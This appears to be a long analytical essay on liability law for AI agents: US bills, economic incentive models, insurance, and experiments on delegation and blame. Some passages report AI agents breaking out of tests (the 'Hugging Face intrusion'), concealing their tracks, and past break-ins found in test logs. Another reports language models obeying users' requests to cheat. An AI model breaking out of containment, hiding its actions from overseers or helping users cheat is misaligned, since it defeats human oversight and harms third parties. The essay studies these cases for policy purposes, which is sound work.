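In the United States, a politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must prove that the newspaper knew its story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that fear of being sued doesn't stop journalists from writing about public affairs. A chatbot has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection when it invents a bribery charge. They would instead ask whether the companies behind it had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of false accusations.

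Under their approach, a court considering the Hugging Face intrusion would ask how likely a break-out was, how much damage it could do, and what a careful company would have done about it. The court would not need to decide what GPT-5.6 Sol wanted or believed. It might examine whether OpenAI watched the test closely enough and how quickly it could have stopped the models. The court could answer most of these questions from OpenAI's own records.

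Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI. Under that principle, a hospital that used software instead of a contract radiologist to read a cancer patient's scan would owe her at least the same duty of care.

Ayres and Balkin say only that current programs don't have intentions in the way that people do, and their proposal would hold even if they were wrong. Someone persuaded by List might object that an agent which plans a break-in over many steps plainly has intentions. But employers are often liable for the deliberate wrongs of employees, so evidence that an agent meant to break in would be a poor reason to excuse its principals.

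The proposal is less attractive for crimes that carry prison sentences. Intent requirements protect liberty, and Ayres and Balkin are right that a program has none to protect, but the engineers who would go to prison in its place have theirs to lose. Suppose an engineer leaves a connection open by honest mistake, and an agent uses it to rob a bank. A court could fairly order the company to repay the money, but it would be grossly unjust to convict the engineer of bank robbery because the law presumes the agent's theft was intended.

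## Two liability proposals and what they do to developers' incentives

An AI developer that expects to pay for damage its agents cause has a financial reason to test them first. In 2026, American legislators proposed two liability rules that would change that expectation in opposite directions. A bill in Illinois would protect developers from lawsuits over some of the worst disasters their models could cause. Two US senators want developers, and the people who use their agents, to face damages and possibly prison when an agent hacks someone.

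### The Illinois shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also known as SB 3444, applies to frontier models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer of such a model would not be liable for a "critical harm". That means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage to property, if the model caused or materially enabled it in one of two ways:

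- Someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person had done it.

A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would get no protection. To be protected, other developers would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of their test results at release. They could redact trade secrets from both documents. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify instead by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for such models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. A developer would not need new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in abilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated.

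SB 3444 differs most from ordinary law in its treatment of carelessness. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. A company that skipped a test any competent engineer would have run may be negligent without being reckless, and under the bill its victims would get nothing from it. The required protocol does little to make up for this. It must summarise the company's tests and the level of risk at which the company would act, but the company chooses both, so it could faithfully follow a weak protocol and keep its protection from liability.

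The threshold can also bar families from suing over the worst accidents. Suppose an agent takes over the controls of a chemical plant on its own, and the leak kills 99 people and injures nobody else. Their families can sue a careless developer, but if one more person dies, none of the hundred families can. A legislature that feared ruinous damages could cap them instead, so that the developer would still pay something for the worst accidents.

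OpenAI supports the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls this a notable shift for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills. The best argument for the bill is probably that a company that wants immunity has to tell the public how it tests its models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a different approach to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He said that companies like his bear a lot of responsibility for their tools, that users and the businesses building on those tools do too, and that the technology needs a new liability framework, but he did not propose how to divide the responsibility. Sharing it is reasonable if the shares cover the whole loss and those who owe them can pay. Under SB 3444, a careless developer's share of a critical harm would be zero, and the victims might have to collect from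 a terrorist or a small business.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then on 22 May 2026 returned it without a recorded vote to the Assignments committee, where it had started. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, would do nearly the reverse. It would let people sue developers over harm from AI products, and would treat deployers as developers if they substantially changed a product or deliberately misused it.

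A third Illinois bill, SB 315, got further than either of the other two. It would require the largest developers to undergo an outside audit every year, but according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, it gives victims no right to sue.

### The senators' bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion and several other intrusions. Hawley argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents are products, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). If a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, Hawley said, the people who made it should be responsible.

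The bill would amend the federal hacking law, which is hard to use when no human intended the attack. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Both could face criminal charges and claims for compensation, and state attorneys general could prosecute as well as the federal government. Murphy said executives might even go to prison.

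A large developer could hardly deny by now that its agents can hack. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), thinks only the first company whose agent hacked something could say it hadn't known. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. This is close to an ordinary negligence test and to the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour. Like their proposal, this test suits damages better than prison sentences, because "should have known" could cover both an executive who cuts the security team after three break-outs and an engineer who forgets to close a connection.

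It is unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to. Much of Hawley's party disagrees with his view. Two other Republicans at the hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, worried about falling behind China.

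The White House has also made a case for liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. That only works if the law does hold them liable, and Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns in the same article that an agent might do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody liable under existing law.

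Some proposals are stricter than the senators' bill. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that Congress should impose strict liability on developers and deployers when an AI cyberattack kills or seriously injures someone.

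The three main proposals would treat the same developer very differently:

| The developer was | SB 3444 (critical harms) | Hawley and Murphy's bill (hacking) | Trahan's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Careless | Not liable, if it met the publication conditions | Liable | Liable |
| Reckless | No protection from existing law | Liable | Liable |

Hawley had also sponsored an earlier bill, with the Democrat Dick Durbin, that would apply product liability to AI systems. In their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, the sponsors argue that Congress need not prescribe particular safety measures, because developers who are liable for harm will have a reason to design safe products. Whether developers would design safe products depends on how much they expect to pay when their products cause harm.

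### One release under four rules

The economist Steven Shavell worked out the standard model of these incentives in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The model assumes that a company takes any precaution that costs less than the liability it avoids.

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. It could spend $40 million on tests that would cut the chance to 0.4%. Counting everyone's losses, the expected costs are:

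Without testing: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million.

With testing: 0.4% × $10 billion + $40 million = $80 million.

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the whole disaster, so it would test, as it ought to.

Now suppose victims can collect only $5 billion, because paying more would bankrupt the company. Without testing, the company expects to pay $50 million in damages. With testing, it expects to pay $20 million in damages plus $40 million for the tests, or $60 million, so it skips the tests. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. In this example, testing saves the company money only if victims can collect more than about $6.7 billion. The richest AI companies could probably pay that, so they would face this problem only in larger disasters, but a start-up with far less money can also buy or rent a dangerous model.

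Negligence works differently because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The tests cost $40 million and prevent $60 million of expected harm, so a sensible court would find it careless to skip them. The company runs the tests because they cost less than the $50 million it would expect to pay in damages if it skipped them, even though victims could still collect only half their losses.

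| Rule | Company's cost if it tests | Company's cost if it doesn't | Does it test? | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, full payment | $80 million | $100 million | Yes | None |
| Strict liability, $5 billion collectable | $60 million | $50 million | No | $50 million |
| Negligence, $5 billion collectable | $40 million | $50 million | Yes | $40 million |
| Complete shield | $40 million | Nothing | No | $100 million |

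Negligence looks best when companies can't pay for all the harm they cause, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that victims have to prove the company was careless. If they could prove it in only three cases out of four, the company's expected bill for skipping the tests would fall to $37.5 million, less than the tests cost.

A negligence rule also leads companies to release agents that they should keep back. Suppose an agent would earn its company $60 million and benefit nobody else. Testing it would cost $40 million, and the tested agent would still cause an expected $40 million of harm, so the company should not release it. Under strict liability with full payment, the company would bear both costs and lose $20 million, so it would keep the agent back. Under negligence, it would pay only for the tests, so it would release the agent and make $20 million, while the victims would bear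 the expected $40 million of harm. A court can check whether a company tested its agent, but it will rarely ask whether the company should have released the agent at all.

SB 3444 gives less protection than the complete shield in the table, because reckless companies lose it. If victims can collect $5 billion, the company would test only if it thought a court was at least 80% likely to call skipping the test reckless after a disaster. A court might be that likely to do so if the company had a memo estimating the risk at 1%. A company that never estimated the risk would be safer in court, which gives it a reason not to find out. The duty to publish a protocol counters this incentive, though how strongly depends on what the company chose to put in the protocol.

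Shavell also compared lawsuits with safety rules, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know much more about the risks than regulators do. That is the best argument for the White House's position, because nobody knows more about a new model than the people who trained it. Rules work better when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or when the company might not be sued. Catastrophes meet the first condition and may well meet the second, so the case for relying on lawsuits alone is weakest for them. In September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), some senators were discussing a mixture of liability and rules that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

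### Punitive damages for a disaster that hasn't happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for strict liability for advanced AI, and for punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company had been running an uninsurable risk, meaning a risk of harm so large that victims could never collect the compensation. Since nobody could make the company pay after a catastrophe, Weil argues that courts should make it pay after the smaller accident. They would not need to find malice or recklessness, which punitive damages usually require.

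The invented company shows how this could work. Half of its possible $10 billion disaster is uncollectable. Suppose the same weaknesses also cause smaller accidents, in which an agent escapes from a test and does $20 million of damage, and that these follow 10% of untested releases and 4% of tested ones. A court adds $500 million in punitive damages to each small accident. Leaving aside the modest compensation for the small accidents themselves, the company's expected costs become:

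Without testing: $50 million for the disaster + 10% × $500 million = $100 million.

With testing: $40 million for the tests + $20 million for the disaster + 4% × $500 million = $80 million.

Those are the same totals as under strict liability with full payment, so the company tests again.

The arithmetic would require a court to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened and decide how closely the small accident was related to it. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. Weil could reply that the present system in effect charges developers nothing for this risk, and that zero is almost certainly a worse estimate.

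The punitive award here is 25 times the compensation, which also creates a legal obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Florida's usual limit of three times the compensation would allow only $60 million, and Tesla's supporters want the courts to apply that limit more tightly. A $60 million award would add $6 million to the expected cost of an untested release and $2.4 million to that of a tested one. That difference is far too small to make the company test.

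The proposal also depends on near misses. If an agent behaves well in every small task and goes wrong only when it can do something enormous, courts will have no small case in which to impose the damages.

### Who would insure it

Weil also wants the law to require insurance. Suppose the invented company had to buy $10 billion of cover. If the insurer can see whether the company has tested the agent, it would charge roughly $100 million for an untested release and $40 million for a tested one. The company would pay for the tests to save $60 million on the premium, even though it could never have paid for the disaster. If the insurer can't tell whether the agent was tested, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the incentive disappears. Compulsory insurance therefore encourages testing only if insurers can inspect models or trust somebody who has.

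Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although another person familiar with the policy said it was much lower. Even $300 million is only 3% of the $10 billion disaster in the example. A legislature that required cover for the full $10 billion might in practice ban the release. A ban would be right for the agent that earns $60 million and risks more than that, but insurers also avoid new risks simply because they have no record of past claims.

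The law on American nuclear power is a compromise. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant's owner must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the bill, up to roughly $16 billion in total. They owe nothing beyond that. Like SB 3444, the Act limits an industry's liability for its worst accidents, but only after the industry has paid a very large sum. It also gives every owner a stake in how carefully the others run their plants. A similar arrangement among AI developers would give OpenAI, for example, a financial interest in Anthropic's safety tests.

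### Evidence from other industries

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested the usual objection to strict liability, that it stops companies from developing useful products. They compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using insurance data to measure each one's expected liability costs. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more research and more new products. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. At very high levels, the effect became negative.

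That is roughly what one would expect if companies respond to moderate liability by designing safer products and to very high liability by leaving the market. But manufacturers that launch many new products may also attract more claims, so the new products could be causing some of the liability. Research spending also doesn't directly measure safety.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines patenting of medical implants before and after lawsuits against a supplier. Around 1990 Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt after many of them failed. The patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont earned very little from selling material for implants, and it and other large suppliers soon stopped selling to companies that made permanent ones. After the lawsuits, patenting of implants fell by about a third relative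 to other medical devices. Galasso and Luo found no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves.

Suppose a hospital start-up pays a developer a few thousand dollars a year to use its general-purpose model for reading patients' notes. If the start-up makes a serious mistake and goes bankrupt, its patients will sue the developer. The developer may decide that medical customers aren't worth the risk. The AI LEAD Act might encourage this because, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer such as the start-up could ask a court to dismiss it from the case when the developer is available and solvent.

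The comparison is limited because DuPont sold plastic and knew little about jaws, so suing it could not have made the implants much better. An AI developer chooses how its model behaves and can quickly change it for every customer. Suing the developer makes the most sense for faults in the model itself, and the least when a start-up uses the model for something the developer had warned against.

Limiting liability can also reduce innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that when American states limited what patients could recover from doctors, patenting of medical devices fell. A likely reason is that doctors buy less equipment for preventing mistakes when they are less afraid of lawsuits. If AI developers were shielded from liability, companies that sell tools for monitoring or testing AI might have fewer buyers.

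The chilling effect is good when it stops the agent that earns $60 million and has expected costs of $80 million, unless that agent would also bring the public $200 million of benefits that the company can't charge for. Strict liability would stop the release even then, because the company pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit. A negligence rule would allow it. A government could also subsidise the release, which would be better than a liability shield because the company would still have a reason to test the agent.

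There is much less evidence about AI developers. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, which was facing Megan Garcia's lawsuit and others, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters that November. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but regulators and journalists were pressing both companies at the same time. Nobody can tell from two cases how much the threat of damages mattered.

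### Refusals and missing records

Liability can also make companies cautious in ways that help nobody. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, compared the treatment of elderly Americans with serious heart disease in states that had limited malpractice claims and states that had not, using patients from 1984, 1987 and 1990. The limits reduced hospital spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the treatment given before the limits had apparently protected doctors from lawsuits without helping patients.

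An AI company can avoid lawsuits by having its model refuse to answer, much as a doctor avoids them by ordering another scan. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler who has just swallowed some. A wrong answer could cost the company millions. A refusal will probably cost it nothing, even if the mother loses twenty minutes looking elsewhere, because it is very hard to sue over an answer you never received. The company would therefore consider the harm from wrong answers and ignore the harm from refusals. Courts could correct some of this by asking what a careful company would have done for all its users together, but each lawsuit comes from someone harmed by an answer.

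Missing records are a more serious problem. Anthropic searched its old test runs and found break-ins by its own models. If each discovery could bring a punitive award of $500 million, another company's lawyers might advise it not to search.

The remedy is to make concealing an incident worse for a company than disclosing it. Stanciuc reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new group on AI, told companies in October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate late notification. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommended requiring companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning and to accept outside evaluators during development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wanted to require companies to disclose their incident logs to third parties, according to LaCasse. These measures would also help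 victims, who can't win under a negligence rule without evidence of what the company did.

### Fewer provable harms is not the same as alignment

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend, within limits they would accept, even when nobody is checking. Liability rewards a company for reducing the harms that somebody can prove in court and collect money for, not directly for making its systems aligned.

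Avoiding liability and preventing harm often go together. If an office agent sometimes deletes customers' files, the customers notice, they know which company to sue, and that company can afford to pay. The cheapest way for the company to avoid those claims is probably to build an agent that doesn't delete files.

A company can sometimes lower its expected damages by making its responsibility harder to prove instead of making harm less likely. Under strict liability with full payment, the company whose agent has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster faces expected damages of $100 million. It can spend $40 million on the tests, which cut the chance of the disaster to 0.4%. It could instead spend the same amount on routing the agent's work through other firms and keeping fewer logs, which would leave the danger unchanged but let victims trace only 40% of disasters back to the company.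 Either plan would cut its expected damages to $40 million, so the company would benefit equally from both, even though only the tests would make anyone safer.

A developer could end up following the second plan even if no executive deliberately chose it. 葉 reports that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to cover their tracks. An agent that does this well causes fewer provable harms than a clumsy one, so a developer that adjusted its training to reduce claims could favour agents that hide their actions better. A developer that cared about alignment would treat the concealment as a worse sign than the intrusion.

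A company also avoids liability equally well whether its agent is unwilling to attack a stranger or merely unable to. Cutting off an agent's internet access prevents intrusions at once, and companies should do it during dangerous tests. But it doesn't change what the agent would do with a connection, and a company that sells agents to book flights and send payments eventually has to connect them. If changing the agent's conduct costs ten times as much as blocking its access and prevents the same number of claims this year, the company has no financial reason to pay for the change until the blocks start to fail.

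A developer can also be liable for an aligned system. A model that does exactly what a fraudster asks is aligned with its user's intentions, but its developer may still deserve to pay damages. Liability makes the developer consider people who never agreed to use the model, whom obedience to users would leave out.

The gap is widest for the largest disasters. The most dangerous agent might pass every test, cause no small accidents, and then do more damage than any company or insurer could cover. Neither the senators' bill nor SB 3444 gives developers much financial reason to look for such an agent specifically. Outside evaluators could look for it before release, when the company can still be stopped and no one has been harmed.

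## Experiments on people who delegate to machines and people who judge them

Shavell's model assumes that companies respond to what they expect to pay and that courts can tell who was careless. Both assumptions are about human behaviour, some of which psychologists have tested directly. Some experiments test whether people behave worse when a machine does the work, and others test whom people blame when the work goes wrong.

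### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the simplest, American participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

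Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to instruct a simple program to do it.

| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose honest, sometimes inflated or always-six reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
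| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In another experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as those in the table.

Köbis and colleagues think people want the money but also want to see themselves as honest. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the misreporting to the program without thinking about the details. Written instructions can also be vague. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

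Honesty also fell by 20 points among people who had to write out their rules, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had not expected this drop.

The finding that only 15% of people using the dial were honest probably makes the increase in cheating sound bigger than it was. Someone who set the dial one notch short of full accuracy counted as a cheat, while someone reporting by hand had to enter a false number. People were not choosing at random, although random choices would have made 14% of them honest, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose maximum profit, roughly two to three times as many as chance would produce. The main results also held when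 the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, so the increase in cheating looks real.

### Agents that do as they are told

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary English, both for a human agent and for a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. The two kinds of agent responded very differently, however. These are the shares that obeyed a request to cheat as much as possible:

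| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

In the tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the amount they declared went to the Red Cross. The researchers offered the human agents a bonus for doing what the writer of the instructions wanted, so agents who refused to cheat gave up the chance of earning it.

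An employer who delegates a duty to another person also gets that person's conscience, which is sometimes inconvenient and sometimes the only thing that stops a fraud. A non-reasoning system doesn't provide a conscience, though its developer can add prohibitions. In these experiments, the most effective prohibition was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. A general reminder about fairness was much less effective, just as "DO NOT ATTACK" restrained Mythos 5 when facts about the victim did not.

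The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These are old now, so the compliance rates may not hold for current models. The results on refusals by human agents should stay accurate for longer.

### Whether delegating weakens the sense of duty

The experiments don't show that people feel less bound by a duty when a machine carries it out. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

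The task also differs from most real duties. The stakes were a few cents, nobody would ask for an explanation, and the temptation was to profit from a lie. A landlord gains nothing when a smoke alarm stays silent, and is likely to fail by forgetting about it, which a dice-rolling task can't measure. The results should carry over best to people who profit from what the machine does and don't have to say how it should do it. Köbis and colleagues give the example of a rent-setting program that was sold as a way to take every opportunity to raise prices. The US Justice Department sued over it for price-fixing.

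Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game in which players contribute to a shared target and may all lose their remaining money if the group falls short. Delegating to artificial agents made players more cooperative, perhaps because players who commit to a plan in advance can't abandon it in irritation when someone else is stingy.

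Two newer experiments produced conflicting results about how people feel afterwards. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine a two-member team at a bank that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants, without indicating which member was at fault. Participants who imagined themselves on the team took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI (47.8 out of 100) than when it was a person (40.8). Across four studies the gap ranged from 7 to 14 points, and it also appeared when participants judged somebody else. They seemed to see the AI as less free to act, and so held the human more responsible for the mistake. The studies were not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their analysis beforehand.

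By contrast, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for right answers and attribute wrong ones to the AI. The most likely explanation for the difference is that these students had made real mistakes, and people accept blame more easily for imaginary ones.

Even Nyilasy and colleagues' result provides little evidence about active responsibility, which means working to prevent harm beforehand. A loan officer might feel terrible about the rejected applicants without having checked any of the AI's recommendations.

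### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad et al. (2020) studied how people assign blame for car crashes. Participants read stories in which a pedestrian died in a crash. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either driver could be a human or a machine.

In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. In these cases, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

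People blamed a machine much less when it had a human partner. In one study, participants rated a fully automated car and its maker at 75.6 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility. The score fell to 59.5 when a human supervised the car and to 48.5 when the car supervised a human. This fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with carmakers and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead.

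Their last study weakens the evidence for a large bias. The gap between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two studies, but only 2.6 points in the last, in which a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read realistic news stories. The smaller gap is statistically reliable but would hardly change a verdict. The jury in Miami put most of the fault on George McGee, as Awad and colleagues would predict, but it punished only Tesla. A trial can reveal facts that a short story omits, such as a company's failure to respond to safety recommendations.

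Other researchers have found no such bias. In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites several studies in which people blamed AIs more than humans.

Some of these results are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. People could blame a self-driving car more than they would blame a human driver for the same crash, yet still put most of the blame on the human when the two share control. That doesn't explain Meier and colleagues' result, since they also studied humans and machines acting together. Attitudes may have changed since 2017, when Awad and colleagues collected their early data and few people had used a machine that seemed to act by itself. Meier and colleagues suggest that people hold machines to human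 standards when they see them as autonomous.

### Blame for the company and praise for the owner

People can still hold a developer responsible when an AI plays a large part in causing harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the human user less responsible when the story included a developer, but their view of the AI barely changed. They judged a developer that ignored the results of its safety evaluations for profit about the same as one that never ran any. A company that avoids testing so that it has nothing to hide may therefore fare better under a recklessness rule than in public opinion.

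People assign praise differently from blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership* describes experiments on property that can act, such as animals and robots. Participants never blamed the property more than its owner for a bad outcome, but they praised the property much more than its owner for a good one. This resembles the credit-blame asymmetry in the case of the gym's owner. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which participants held an AI driving assistant partly responsible for successes as well as failures, even though they insisted that it was only a tool.

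### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

The clearest evidence about juries comes from medicine. A team including Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University gave more than 1,300 people one of two cases in which a patient or family was suing a radiologist, over either a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

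| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and only 1% of the scans it clears have an abnormality | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein calls the extra risk of disagreeing with a correct AI an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

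Some of the penalty is reasonable, though. A radiologist who dismisses a warning about a particular spot had a better chance to find the bleed than one who got no warning. Dismissing a warning is easier to excuse if half of them are false, and participants who learned this about the brain-bleed software were more lenient.

The 1% figure is more troubling, because it can make poor software look good. In the Swedish screening trial, about eight women in a thousand had a cancer that doctors found at screening or before the next screening was due. A program that cleared every woman without analysing her scan would have been wrong about only 0.8% of them. A defence lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that fewer than 1% of the scans this program clears contain a cancer, and the jury might conclude that the tumour was very hard to see.

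How a radiologist uses the software also affects the verdict. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up to the study. For the same mistake, nearly 75% of mock jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality.

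### Doctors who follow the advice

Lawyers had worried that doctors would ignore good AI advice for fear of being sued. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia and colleagues, 2021) found little sign of this among Americans. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

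| The AI's advice and the doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Americans seem to have given about equal weight to whether a doctor gave the usual treatment and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. They rated a doctor who did both most favorably and one who did neither least favorably. The German doctors were the most forgiving group, and they rated accepting unusual advice as highly as accepting standard advice. But only 248 of them took part, so small differences could easily have gone undetected.

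Both sets of experiments imply that a doctor has a selfish reason to agree with the software. Agreeing is harmless when the software is right, but hospitals keep a radiologist partly to catch its mistakes. A radiologist who is afraid to dismiss a false alarm will send healthy patients for biopsies, and those patients seldom sue.

### Where the blame goes when nobody can blame the machine

AI systems can't be defendants, so real verdicts don't show how much jurors would blame them. To investigate this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault.

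The fact that participants blamed the AI doesn't show that it deserved blame. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) found that human-like behaviour is one of the things that lead people to see a machine as a moral agent, but a company can make a chatbot more talkative without making it more culpable. Popular opinion doesn't settle disputes among philosophers either. Meier and colleagues found that blaming one party more led people to blame the other less, but Kiener, who denies that sharing responsibility reduces it, could reply that the participants were mistaken.

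But their opinions matter a great deal to a victim, because people like them sit on juries. Nguyen and colleagues next told participants that the AI was not a legal person and had them divide the fault again without it. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the cases in which participants had blamed the AI, depending on the measure. This is some evidence for Danaher's fear that people who couldn't punish a robot would find a scapegoat.

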